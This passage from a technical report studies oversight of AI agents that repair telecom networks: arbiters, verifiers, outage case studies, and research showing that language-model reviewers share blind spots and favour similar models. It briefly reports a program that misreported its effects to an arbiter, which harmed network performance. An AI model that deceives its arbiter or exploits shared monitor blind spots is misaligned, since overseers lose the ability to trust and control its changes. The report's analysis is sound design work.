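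Natanzi and Tang then added an arbiter, a program that had to approve every change. It allowed a change only if the two groups' shares together fitted within the total, the setting had not changed in the past eight seconds, and the change was large enough to matter. When proposals conflicted, the customers' service targets took priority over energy saving. The table gives averages from five six-minute runs of each set-up.

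| Set-up | Swing in total capacity (blocks) | First group missed its delay target | Second group missed its speed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Delay agent alone | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 8.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents, with arbiter | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

The arbiter almost eliminated the swings and protected the second group. But the delay agent acting alone harmed that group more than the two agents did together, so conflict between agents was only part of the problem. Of the arbiter's 548 refusals, 98% came from its basic limit on capacity and 2% from the eight-second wait.

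The network with no agents did better than the arbitrated one for the first group and about as well for the second. Delay was a noisy measure because the simulated radio often exceeded the delay target whatever the agents did. Still, the arbiter mainly prevented harm caused by the agents themselves.

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, examined whether software should resolve every conflict immediately. They simulated 13 base stations and 117 phones, with one program raising transmission power for coverage and another lowering it to save energy. Their software predicts the resulting signal strength, allowing for its own past errors. If the signal would clearly stay above the minimum, it allows both commands. If the signal would clearly fall below the minimum, it reduces or blocks the power cut. In uncertain cases, it delays the power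 cut for up to a second and checks again.

The signal was below the minimum at 93% of decisions when nothing resolved the conflicts, 79% when the coverage program always won, and 58% with the new method, which also used slightly less energy. In one run with 400 conflicts, the new method made 30% fewer full interventions than the fixed rule. A short wait can therefore be worthwhile, but the signal was still too weak at more than half of decisions, so resolving the conflicts did not solve the underlying coverage problem.

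Conflicts between programs are easy to detect when the programs declare the resources they need. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a real radio and five phones. One program divided a cell's capacity among three groups of users, and another guaranteed 40% of the cell to one phone in each group. The guarantees added up to 120%, so conflict was certain. In 17 minutes the software logged 147 direct and 49 indirect conflicts, all of which it could find by simple arithmetic. It also logged 11 possible implicit conflicts, but the researchers caution that changing traffic could have caused them. They did not measure whether the conflicts affected users.

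Implicit conflicts remain the least understood. In their survey, Wadud and colleagues found no study that followed such a conflict on a physical controller from detection to confirmed recovery. Conflicts between domains may often be implicit because separate teams and suppliers keep the records, but the tests described here all stay within the radio network.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a timing conflict between automated programs disrupted AWS services for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes conventional automation and does not mention AI agents, but agents that repair a network could clash in the same way.

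DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. To reach it, a program looks up its address in DNS, the internet's address directory. AWS constantly adds and removes capacity, so it automated the upkeep of these records. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that each address should point to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations, so that updates continue if one of them fails. The outage began as follows:

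1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began updating the addresses. Unusually long delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans to every address. It then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and the result of that check was now out of date.
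5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although it was now in use. The address record became empty, and the system was left in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

From 11:48 pm Pacific time, programs that looked up the address could not connect to DynamoDB. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the records by hand at 2:25 am.

Every program had followed its rules. While one Enactor was updating an address, the others could not change it. This kept two updates from mixing, but it did not stop an old plan from replacing a newer one. Checking the plan's age at the moment of the update would have prevented this.

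Restoring the records did not end the outage. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, has a management system that must regularly renew its contact with each physical machine, which it could not do without DynamoDB. When DynamoDB returned, so many machines needed renewal that attempts timed out before finishing, then went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. From 4:14 am engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the management system, which recovered by 5:28 am.

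A backlog then delayed the network settings for new servers. Automatic health checks tested some of these servers before their settings arrived, and the results alternated between failure and success. Load balancers therefore kept removing healthy capacity and putting it back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. At 9:36 am engineers ended the connection errors by switching off the automatic failover.

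The outage also exposed a hidden dependency in Redshift, a data-analysis service. A defect made Redshift call a system in Virginia, so for about an hour and a half users could not run queries with one type of credential in any AWS region.

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the timing fault. It also decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and to test the recovery of EC2's management system.

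### Remedies and their cost in repair time

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What adds to repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Wide reading, narrow writing | Damage outside the part under repair | Getting permission, or handing over the repair |
| One writer at a time | Overlapping changes | Queueing |
| Central arbiter | Clashes between goals | The decision, and a new plan after a refusal |
| Limit on simultaneous changes | One mistake reaching many sites | Repairing in batches |
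| Waiting periods | Reactions to old readings | A pause after each change |

Giving the agent broad read access but narrow write access is the best place to start, because it keeps the agent's diagnostic advantage. In the forty-site example, the agent reads records from several domains but needs to change only one list on one router, and its credentials can enforce that limit. The drawback is the delay when a repair needs wider permission, from two to 20 minutes in the earlier example. Narrow write access also does not stop another agent from changing the same router.

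Letting only one agent write at a time prevents that but creates a queue. If four agents each need the same link for ten minutes, the last one waits half an hour. Locking only the equipment that the repairs share shortens the queue, but the lock has to cover everything the change affects. In the example of the two links, the radio agent and the transport agent change different devices, so locks on individual devices would let both proceed. They need a shared lock on moving traffic between links A and B. As the AWS outage showed, the system should also reject any change based on an older version of the settings.

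A central arbiter is most useful when goals conflict, because the operator has to state which matters more. In *xTRUCE* (2026), agents for speed, energy, interference and load can only propose changes. The arbiter treats the speed of protected users as a firm requirement and most other goals as softer targets. In Natanzi and Tang's test, the arbiter's checks took negligible time compared with the quarter of a second needed to apply a change, but a more elaborate arbiter in Wadud and colleagues' survey, one that records every decision in a shared ledger, averaged 15.4 seconds. That would be acceptable for most repairs but far too slow for an xApp. If the arbiter fails, every repair that depends on it has to wait.

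A limit on simultaneous changes delays repairs more when a fault is widespread. Suppose 50 routers need the same repair, and changing and checking each one takes ten minutes. Repairing them all at once takes ten minutes, but a bad change would affect all 50. Repairing them one by one takes more than eight hours. Batches of 1, 4, 15 and 30 take 40 minutes, and a mistake that shows up in the first check affects only one router. The limit should apply to all agents together, because five agents that may each change ten routers could change 50 at once.

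Waiting periods have to be longer than the time a change takes to show up in the readings. Natanzi and Tang's proof that their arbitrated system will settle depends on this condition. They chose a wait of eight seconds because a change took about seven to show up. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) is more cautious about such guarantees because real radio networks are unpredictable and controllers can observe only part of them. It also recommends limiting the rate, size and reach of changes.

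If traffic figures arrive every five minutes, a safe wait between steps might be six minutes, which adds 18 minutes to a four-step repair. More frequent readings would reduce this delay. *Agentic Open RAN* (2026) lets a language model adjust some waiting periods within fixed bounds. An agent should be able to undo its own change immediately, or a bad change would stay in place for the whole waiting period.

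### Where suppliers and operators meet

When one supplier builds all the controllers, it can list their interactions in advance. With several suppliers, an operator often cannot see how each program makes its decisions, so an arbiter may have to rely on what the programs declare. In a five-cell simulation that Wadud and colleagues review, a program that reported false values to the arbiter cut overall performance by 10%. Natanzi and Tang suggest comparing each agent's declared effects with its actual effects and isolating agents whose declarations are wrong.

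According to Wadud and colleagues, current standards define responsibilities and interfaces for handling conflicts but set no common rule for deciding which program should take priority. An operator therefore has to cover this in its contracts with suppliers, for instance by requiring each supplier to list the settings its agent can change and to send every change through the operator's arbiter.

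Conflicts between companies are harder to manage. Operators may share spectrum or use sites run by a neutral host, a company that provides equipment to several operators. The survey found no O-RAN specification for resolving conflicts between separate controllers of the same kind, so the companies may need their own agreement.

Suppose a shared base station freezes and takes ten minutes to restart. One operator's agent restarts it immediately. Eight minutes later, the other operator's agent finds the station still down and restarts it again, so customers wait 18 minutes. If only the host operator's agent could restart the station, and that agent took five minutes to act on a request, service would return after 15 minutes. The operators' agreement should set a maximum response time and name who may act if the host misses it.

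## What do the checks on a change catch, and what do they miss?

Each check on a change catches only the harm that its rules, model or measurements cover. A mathematical proof can rule out broken connections in every failure it covers, but only in a model of the network. Measurements taken after a change describe the real network, but by then customers may already have lost service. At AT&T in 2024, staff skipped a required review and the tests were inadequate. At Optus in 2025, most of the checks took place, but emergency calls still failed for almost 14 hours. If harmful changes are rare, most of the changes that even an accurate check rejects will be good ones, so engineers need to see the evidence behind each rejection.

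### Seven kinds of check

A verifier is anything that checks whether a proposed change is safe or a finished repair has worked. It is a gate if the change can't go ahead without its approval.

| Check | What it needs | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy rules | The exact change and a set of rules | The change breaks none of the rules | Harm that nobody wrote a rule for |
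| Mathematical analysis | Configurations, a model of the equipment and a list of requirements | The requirements hold in every situation the model covers | Behaviour outside the model and requirements nobody listed |
| Digital twin | A current copy of the network and a set of tests | The change passes those tests on the copy | Differences between the copy and the network, and untested situations |
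| Second language model | The plan and the evidence for it | Nothing for certain, because it only gives an opinion | Facts missing from its input |
| Human approval | The plan, the evidence and time to study them | A named person accepts the change | Whatever the approver can't see or has no time to check |
| Canary release | A small part of the network that resembles the rest | The change worked there while engineers watched | Rare equipment, delayed effects and overloads that need many users |
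| Measurement afterwards | A measure for each service and area | The measured services still work | Services and areas nobody measures separately |

### Policy rules

A rule engine compares a proposed change with rules that engineers wrote, such as "no restarts outside the maintenance window" or "never remove label 130, which carries management traffic". It gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can see which rule caused a refusal.

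In the forty-site example, the technician's faulty edit would pass both rules. A rule against removing any label that working sites use would stop it, but somebody would have to think of that rule, and the engine would need current records of which sites use which label.

Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026), in *Aether*, describe a similar gap in the automation tools operators already use. These tools check that a configuration has the right form, but not whether it would break a critical policy once it took effect.

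### What a mathematical proof covers

Data-plane verification checks whether the tables that routers use to forward packets meet a requirement, such as "every site can reach the core". Control-plane verification starts from the configurations and works out which forwarding tables the routers would build, including when links fail.

One common method turns the configurations into a logical formula and uses a program called a solver to look for a way to break the requirement. The solver might find that site 12 loses its connection to the core if links 3 and 7 both fail. An engineer can then decide whether this counterexample matters. If the solver proves there is no counterexample, the requirement holds in every situation the formula covers. This is much stronger than testing cases one at a time, because a network with 40 links has 780 pairs of links that could fail together, and more than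 a trillion combinations of any size.

However, the proof applies to a model of the network. Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever explain in *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) that experts write these models by hand and that no document fully describes what routers do. Suppliers depart from published standards, their manuals are incomplete, and router behaviour changes between software releases. For example, one standard specifies the order in which a router compares two properties of competing routes, but the reference software in their experiment used the opposite order. A proof based on a model that follows the standard could therefore show that traffic is safe on a path that the traffic doesn't take.

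Protogeros and colleagues had AI coding agents correct a model wherever it disagreed with reference software. For $19 to $42 per run, the agents added three features the model had lacked. The finished versions agreed with the reference in all of the 544 to 648 tests per run. But earlier versions had passed all the existing tests and then failed new ones, so passing doesn't prove that a model is right everywhere. One finished version would be no help in an urgent repair because it couldn't analyse a network of 18 routers within 20 minutes, while another that gave the same answers took 0.16 seconds.

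A proof also covers only the requirements that engineers list. Suppose the only requirement is that all one hundred sites can reach the core. The tool would approve a change that sent all their traffic over one low-capacity link or blocked emergency calls, because every site would still have a path to the core.

Adding a requirement helps only if the checking tool's model of the network includes the relevant details. Batfish, which Protogeros and colleagues used in the Cornetto benchmark, analyses routing and packet filters but not traffic, according to Auge and colleagues. So it can't prove anything about congestion. VLAN labels work at a lower level than routing, so an operator should check that such a tool models them before relying on it to find a missing one.

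### Digital twins and the Swisscom trial

A digital twin lets engineers or agents test a change before it reaches the live network. Auge and colleagues describe a trade-off between detail and the size of the network a twin can cover. Mathematical models can cover large networks but leave out much of the equipment's behaviour. Emulation reproduces the quirks of suppliers' equipment but needs far more computing power. A physical laboratory is the most faithful and the hardest to scale up.

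The copy also has to be current. A twin made at midnight would not include the technician's 02:10 edit, so an agent testing its repair on that twin would find label 110 already on the list and might conclude that the router was not at fault.

Swisscom, Switzerland's largest operator, tried this approach on a past outage. *Driving autonomous network operations* (Carofiglio, d'Souza and colleagues, 2025) reports that a routine change to traffic routing passed tests in Swisscom's physical laboratory and then disrupted service. The tests had missed an effect on a dependent service. The change also did not copy a metric, a number that routers use to compare routes, from one part of the network to another. Without the right metric, two routers can each calculate that the best path runs through the other, so packets circulate between them and never arrive. Engineers call this a forwarding loop.

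In a four-month trial, Cisco's Outshift unit built a twin from Swisscom's inventory, configuration and monitoring data. One AI agent worked out which equipment and services the change could affect, another wrote tests for those risks, and a third ran the tests with a formal verification tool. The system rejected the original change. After engineers corrected it, all the tests passed.

The trial shows that a twin can reproduce a real fault that a good laboratory missed. It is much weaker evidence that the twin would have prevented the outage, because the team already knew the cause when it chose this failure and could make sure the twin included the details needed to reproduce it. Cisco, which plans to build the technology into its products, also co-wrote the account. In a harder test, the faulty change would be mixed with many harmless ones, and the people building the twin would not know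 which one caused the outage.

*Aether*, by engineers from the same two companies, reports a wider evaluation on artificial changes and past incidents from a large internet provider. The system detected 100% of the errors, with diagnostic coverage of 92% to 96%. It took six to seven minutes, which would add 240 to 280 site-minutes to an outage at forty sites. That delay is reasonable if it avoids a serious mistake. But a detection rate doesn't measure how many good changes a system rejects.

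### Review by a second model

A second language model can review a repair plan for mistakes that no rule covers, such as a rollback that would remove the agent's own connection to the router. In *NetInjectBench*, a second check by the same model prevented most but not all unsafe actions, so an operator couldn't rely on such a check alone.

If the reviewing model reads only the agent's summary, it can judge whether the plan follows from the summary, but not whether the summary is true. It should therefore get the router's settings, the alarms and the change log directly from the systems that hold them. Even then, it may make the same mistakes as the agent's model, particularly if both come from the same supplier.

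### Canary release and measurement after the change

In a canary release, the operator applies a change to a small part of the network, watches it, and then continues or reverses it. Bilal and colleagues include canary rules among the gates that an agent must not be able to bypass. A canary can reveal problems that nobody modelled because it runs on real equipment with real customers, but a bad change harms a few of those customers.

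A small canary can easily miss a problem with rare equipment. Suppose a change breaks an old type of radio unit that 5% of sites use. If the operator tries the change at ten random sites, there is a 60% chance that none of them has the old unit. With 60 random sites, the chance falls to about 5%. Choosing at least one site with each type of equipment is more efficient.

Some harm appears only at full scale, such as the overload when phones at thousands of sites reconnect at once. Some changes also can't be tried on a small part of the network first. The forty-site repair is a single edit to one router, and a change to one component in the core may affect the whole country.

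Measuring service after the change is the last check and the only one that can confirm a repair worked on the live network. Its usefulness depends on which services the operator measures, how finely it breaks down the readings by area, and whether staff act on them.

### AT&T, February 2024: missing reviews and a protective shutdown

At 2:42 am on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added a new, misconfigured component to the company's mobile network during routine maintenance. Three minutes later, customers across the United States lost voice and 5G data service. The outage affected more than 125 million devices, blocked more than 92 million voice calls and prevented more than 25,000 emergency calls to 911, according to *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) by the FCC, the US communications regulator.

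| Check | What the regulator found |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | They revealed neither the wrong configuration nor the damage it could do. |
| Peer review | AT&T's procedures required it, but it did not take place. |
| Confirmation of approval | A second employee loaded the change, and AT&T had no adequate control to ensure that somebody had approved it. |
| Tests after installation | If staff ran any, the tests did not identify the fault. |

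AT&T's written rules required peer review, but staff could load the change without it. The company has since adopted procedures under which maintenance can't take place without confirmation that the required reviews are complete.

The network's automatic protection then turned the fault into a nationwide outage. A neighbouring component lacked the controls that would have contained the error, so it passed the faulty traffic further into the network. This triggered Protection Mode, which automatically disconnected every device to stop the failure from spreading to other systems. The FCC does not estimate what would have happened without Protection Mode, so the shutdown may have prevented other damage. But the FCC concludes that proper controls on the neighbouring component would have prevented the outage.

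Removing the faulty component took almost two hours. Phones then tried to reconnect all at once, and the registration systems couldn't handle the load. The regulator criticised AT&T for not preparing for this surge. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 pm, nearly ten hours after the outage began, but some 911 calls still failed that afternoon.

A twin that copied the configurations but omitted Protection Mode would have predicted a much smaller problem. Tests of a change should therefore include the automatic responses it could trigger and how the network recovers from them.

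In a November 2024 notice to communications providers, the FCC concluded that following established practices could probably have prevented or reduced the AT&T outage. These practices include testing a change under realistic load before its first use, verifying it before and after installation, and having a written plan to reverse it. All were nearly a decade old or older. The outage is therefore better evidence of what happens when staff can skip checks than of what good checks miss.

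### Optus, September 2025: why monitoring did not show the failure

On 18 September 2025, most emergency calls from Optus customers in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales failed for almost 14 hours. Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) reports that more than 450 calls failed and that the outage has been linked to two deaths.

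Nokia was upgrading firewalls for Optus, an Australian operator. According to iTnews' *Optus says traffic not diverted away from firewall before upgrade*, staff should have diverted the calls, locked the equipment behind the firewall, upgraded the firewall, then unlocked the equipment and returned the calls. They locked the equipment without first diverting the calls. Ordinary calls soon took another route, but most emergency calls did not.

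Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, which the industry newsletter CommsDay summarised in articles republished by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association. Optus's change request did not clearly call for a diversion, and Nokia chose a 2022 procedure that did not automatically include one. Three peer reviews missed the omission. Nokia also rated the work "no impact", so the change skipped a deeper engineering review, and it did not go to senior reviewers because the equipment was classified as low-risk. Even when the review rules are correct, a wrong label can cause the wrong ones to be applied. Software could reduce this risk by calculating the possible impact from the network map instead of relying on the label.

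Once the work began, there were several signs of trouble:

| Sign | Why it did not lead to action |
|---|---|
| Ordinary calls | They were connecting normally. |
| National call volumes | The failures were too small a share to stand out. |
| Failed emergency calls | Optus had no alarm for them. |
| First equipment alert | Nokia attributed it to the planned work. |
| Second equipment alert | Optus asked whether the firewall work had caused it, but nobody investigated. |
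| Call failure rates after the change | They were rising, but the staff checking them did not notice. |
| Complaints from five customers | Call-centre staff followed a script and did not escalate them. |

Two days after the outage, Optus drafted a statement saying that initial tests and monitoring had not shown a problem with calls. Australia's Department of Infrastructure later released the draft. Schott's review contradicts part of it, finding that warning signs had been present for more than 13 hours. According to both accounts, the failure was not visible in national figures.

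The review counted 605 attempted emergency calls in the affected area, of which 150 connected, so about 455 (75%) failed. Suppose Optus customers made 10,000 emergency calls nationally in the same period. The failures would then be less than 5% of the national total, which could pass for ordinary variation.

Telstra, which answers emergency calls for the whole country, did not notice the outage either. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that 66 callers got through on other companies' networks. Those calls did not stand out on Telstra's dashboards because they were spread over three regions and 14 hours.

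Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 pm. Nokia received the instruction to unlock the equipment at 2:20 pm, and service returned within minutes. Optus now monitors emergency call volumes and failure rates state by state. In July 2026, the Australian regulator took Optus to court, alleging that it breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026).

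The outage also shows that earlier successes in a staged upgrade are not evidence that a changed procedure is safe. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) notes that 15 of the 18 planned firewall upgrades had succeeded before this one. Staff had not isolated the equipment in any of the six previous upgrades of this type, but this time an engineer chose to isolate it as a precaution. An operator should start a new canary when the procedure changes, even if the purpose of the work stays the same.

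Surfing Complexity also disputes the review's conclusion that the mistakes came from carelessness and poor discipline. The engineer who did the work followed a procedure that colleagues had chosen and reviewed, and alerts during maintenance are often ambiguous. The review does not explain why the wrong procedure looked reasonable at the time. This criticism is useful to an operator designing approvals for agents, because telling reviewers to be more careful would leave the same misleading labels and alerts in place.

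### Why most rejections can be wrong

Suppose agents and engineers propose 250 changes in a night, about as many as Indosat makes, and 5 of them are harmful. A check catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. On average, the results are:

| | Harmful changes | Good changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4.5 | 12.25 | 16.75 |
| Approved | 0.5 | 232.75 | 233.25 |
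| Total | 5 | 245 | 250 |

On average, the check misses one harmful change every two nights and wrongly rejects about 12 good changes a night. About 73% of its rejections are wrong (12.25 out of 16.75) because good changes outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1.

The check is still valuable because a rejected change has a 27% chance of being harmful, compared with 2% for an average change and 0.2% for an approved one. But engineers who find that three in four rejections are mistaken may stop investigating them. If they override half of all rejections without looking, another 2.25 harmful changes go through on average, and the check and the engineers together stop only 45% of harmful changes instead of 90%.

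Catching more harmful changes does little to make the check's rejections more reliable. If it caught all five, 71% of its rejections would still be wrong. Reducing wrongful rejections from 5% to 1% of good changes would lower that share to 35%. Operators should therefore ask suppliers how often the check catches harmful changes, how often it rejects good ones, and what share of the changes in the test were harmful. A test in which half the changes are harmful will make rejections seem far more reliable than they would be in daily use.

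### What an approver needs to see

A human approver may know something that isn't in any database, such as whether the technician removed label 110 on purpose. But human checks failed in two ways in the Optus case, where a plan with a missing step passed three reviews and staff dismissed genuine alerts because planned work was under way. Neither failure involved AI advice, so the case doesn't show how often engineers would wrongly accept or reject an agent's proposals. An approver who receives many plausible plans and many false alarms from an agent could still make both mistakes.

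Workload makes this more likely. Reviewing all 250 changes for ten minutes each would take almost 42 hours, while spending 20 minutes on each of the roughly 17 rejected changes would take less than six. People should therefore focus on rejections and on changes that could affect many customers, and leave routine changes to software.

For the forty-site repair, an approver would need to see:

- the router's current list, the proposed list, and the one label that differs
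- the evidence for the diagnosis, including the six failed sites that never received the software update
- the sites that would lose service if the agent were wrong
- any differences from the usual procedure for this repair
- the checks that ran, and what each one left out
- the measurements that would make the agent stop, and how it would undo the change

The list of differences might have helped at Optus, where the upgrade differed from the previous six by isolating the equipment. When a check rejects a change, a concrete counterexample is more useful than a risk score of 0.83 because it gives an engineer something to verify. For example, she can quickly check whether site 12 would lose its connection to the core if links 3 and 7 failed.

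A change that needs a person's approval also has to be held if the approver doesn't reply. Before the Optus work began, Nokia told Optus that it would proceed that night. According to the account republished by TelSoc, Nokia received no reply, and the work went ahead. The agent should wait for an explicit yes and pass the request to another engineer if none arrives.

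## What happens when many agents depend on the same verifier?

When many agents depend on one verifier, a mistake in it can let the same harmful change through everywhere, and a breakdown can either stop every repair or leave every repair unchecked. A second verifier helps much less than it seems to if both tend to miss the same harmful changes, and experiments with human programmers and with language models suggest that this is common. Sharing also has an advantage, because one verifier that engineers test well will probably make fewer mistakes than twenty that they neglect. An operator can keep much of that advantage and reduce the risks by adding a different kind of check and a way to reach the equipment that still works when the network is down.

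### Four things that verifiers can share

In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several supposedly separate protections fail. Verifiers in twenty regions may not give an operator twenty separate protections, because they can have a lot in common.

| What they share | How a harmful change could pass everywhere | How every check could stop |
|---|---|---|
| The checking service, one program that all regions call | A bug in the program approves it | The program crashes |
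| The underlying model, either a language model or a mathematical model of routers | The model misrepresents how a router behaves | The supplier's service is overloaded |
| The network data, such as one inventory of links | The inventory omits a link, so a busy router looks idle | The inventory is unreachable |
| The written policy | No rule mentions emergency calls | A badly formed rule crashes every copy |

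If verifiers stop sharing one of these, they still share the others. In the forty-site example, two verifiers from different suppliers would both be wrong about the router if they read the same midnight copy of its settings, because label 110 was still on the list then. Bilal and colleagues call for systems outside the agent to enforce safeguards independently. Such safeguards can be fully independent of the agent and still all depend on the same data.

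### Passing a harmful change and being unavailable

A verifier can approve a harmful change by mistake. It can also fail to respond, in which case the software around it must either hold every change (fail closed) or let every change through unchecked (fail open). Failing closed may leave forty sites out of service while a correct repair waits.

When several AI models share a check, its failure can disrupt them all. On 27 February 2026, Google Cloud changed the configuration of a safety filter used by all its Gemini models. The filter lost capacity, and for almost two hours customers received more errors than usual from every Gemini model. An operator whose repair agent used one Gemini model and whose reviewing agent used another could have lost both at once.

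Adding verifiers reduces the risk of approving a harmful change but makes it more likely that one will be unavailable. A verifier that is down 0.1% of the time is unavailable for about nine hours a year. If every change needs approval from two such verifiers and they fail at different times, repairs stop for about 17 hours a year.

### How much a second verifier helps

Let m be the probability that a verifier misses a harmful change. If two verifiers miss changes independently, the probability that both miss the same one is m × m, or 0.25% when m is 5%.

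Correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly the misses go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both verifiers always miss the same changes. For two verifiers with the same m, the definition is:

ρ = (P(both miss) − m²) / (m(1 − m))

Rearranging it gives the probability that a harmful change gets past both:

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%, which is about ten times the 0.25% for independent verifiers.

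| Correlation | Harmful changes that both miss | Share of one verifier's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 almost triples the share of harmful changes that get past both.

Adding more verifiers of the same kind may help very little. Suppose that 25 in every 1,000 harmful changes involve a router feature that no verifier models correctly, and that each verifier also misses another 25 at random. One verifier then misses 50, two together miss 25.6, and three together miss 25.02. The third verifier catches only about 0.6 more per 1,000 because almost all the remaining misses involve the feature that none of them models correctly.

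A second verifier also rejects some good changes. If each verifier wrongly rejects 5% of good changes and every change needs both approvals, the operator loses 9.75% of good changes when those errors are independent. With 245 good changes a night, wrongful rejections would rise from about 12 to about 24. If the second verifier misses mostly the same bad changes as the first, it may catch too few additional ones to justify the extra rejections.

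### Why losing twenty regions at once is different

Suppose agents in 20 regions use the same repair procedure, and the procedure is harmful in a way few people would anticipate. Each verifier has a 1% chance of a blind spot for it, and any region whose verifier has the blind spot loses service. The expected loss is 20 × 1%, or 0.2 regions, whether the regions share a verifier or each have their own. But if they share one, either all 20 lose service or none do, while with separate verifiers the loss can be limited to a few regions.

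| Outcome | One shared verifier | Twenty independent verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| No region fails | 99% | 81.8% |
| One or two regions fail | 0% | 18.1% |
| Three or more fail | 1% (all 20) | 0.1% |
| All 20 fail | 1% | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |

The average does not show this difference because it counts 20 failed regions as exactly 20 times as bad as one. That is wrong for a telecom network whose regions support each other. When one region fails, its neighbours can lend capacity, a core site elsewhere can take over its customers, and crews can travel there. None of this help is available when all the regions fail.

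Suppose the healthy regions can fully cover for one or two failed regions, but not for three or more. The expected number of regions whose customers lose service is 0.2 with the shared verifier and about 0.003 with independent ones, a difference of about 65 times. These figures assume that nobody notices the harm in one region before the agents act in the others. If the regions made the repair on different nights, a shared blind spot would probably harm one region instead of 20.

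### Programs that failed on the same inputs

The assumption that separate verifiers fail independently comes from N-version programming, an old idea in software engineering. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

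Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of another version they had checked thoroughly.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But in 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. In two of those tests, eight programs failed together.

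The shared mistakes mostly came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Using programs from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since all those in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others.

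Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other problems, and the programs they tested had at most about a thousand lines. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of describing it inaccurately. The finding still gives operators a good reason not to assume that verifiers solving the same hard problem fail independently.

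Testing also cannot always show whether verifiers fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. Suppose two verifiers each miss one harmful change in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will miss the same change once in a million, so engineers would need millions of harmful test changes to confirm that rate.

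N-version programming is becoming popular again because language models can write extra versions of a program cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Cost used to be the main obstacle, but an operator could now use language models to write five verifiers in an afternoon. The lower cost doesn't make the verifiers independent, particularly if the same model writes all five.

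### Language models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer.

| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random guessing |
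|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

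This agreement makes a model a poor judge of similar models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated nearly all models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were mistaken. A weak reviewing agent could therefore approve the repair agent's mistakes and reject some of its best repairs.

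Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. For example, two unrelated models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions. The researchers' measure counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

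A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The researchers then asked nine models to judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

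These results don't give a value for ρ in the formula above, because the 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while ρ depends on how often both are wrong. The questions also test general knowledge, and the models are older than those operators now use. A network repair can go wrong in far more ways than a question with four options, which might make identical mistakes rarer. But two verifiers can fail together without making identical mistakes, because they can approve the same harmful change for different reasons.

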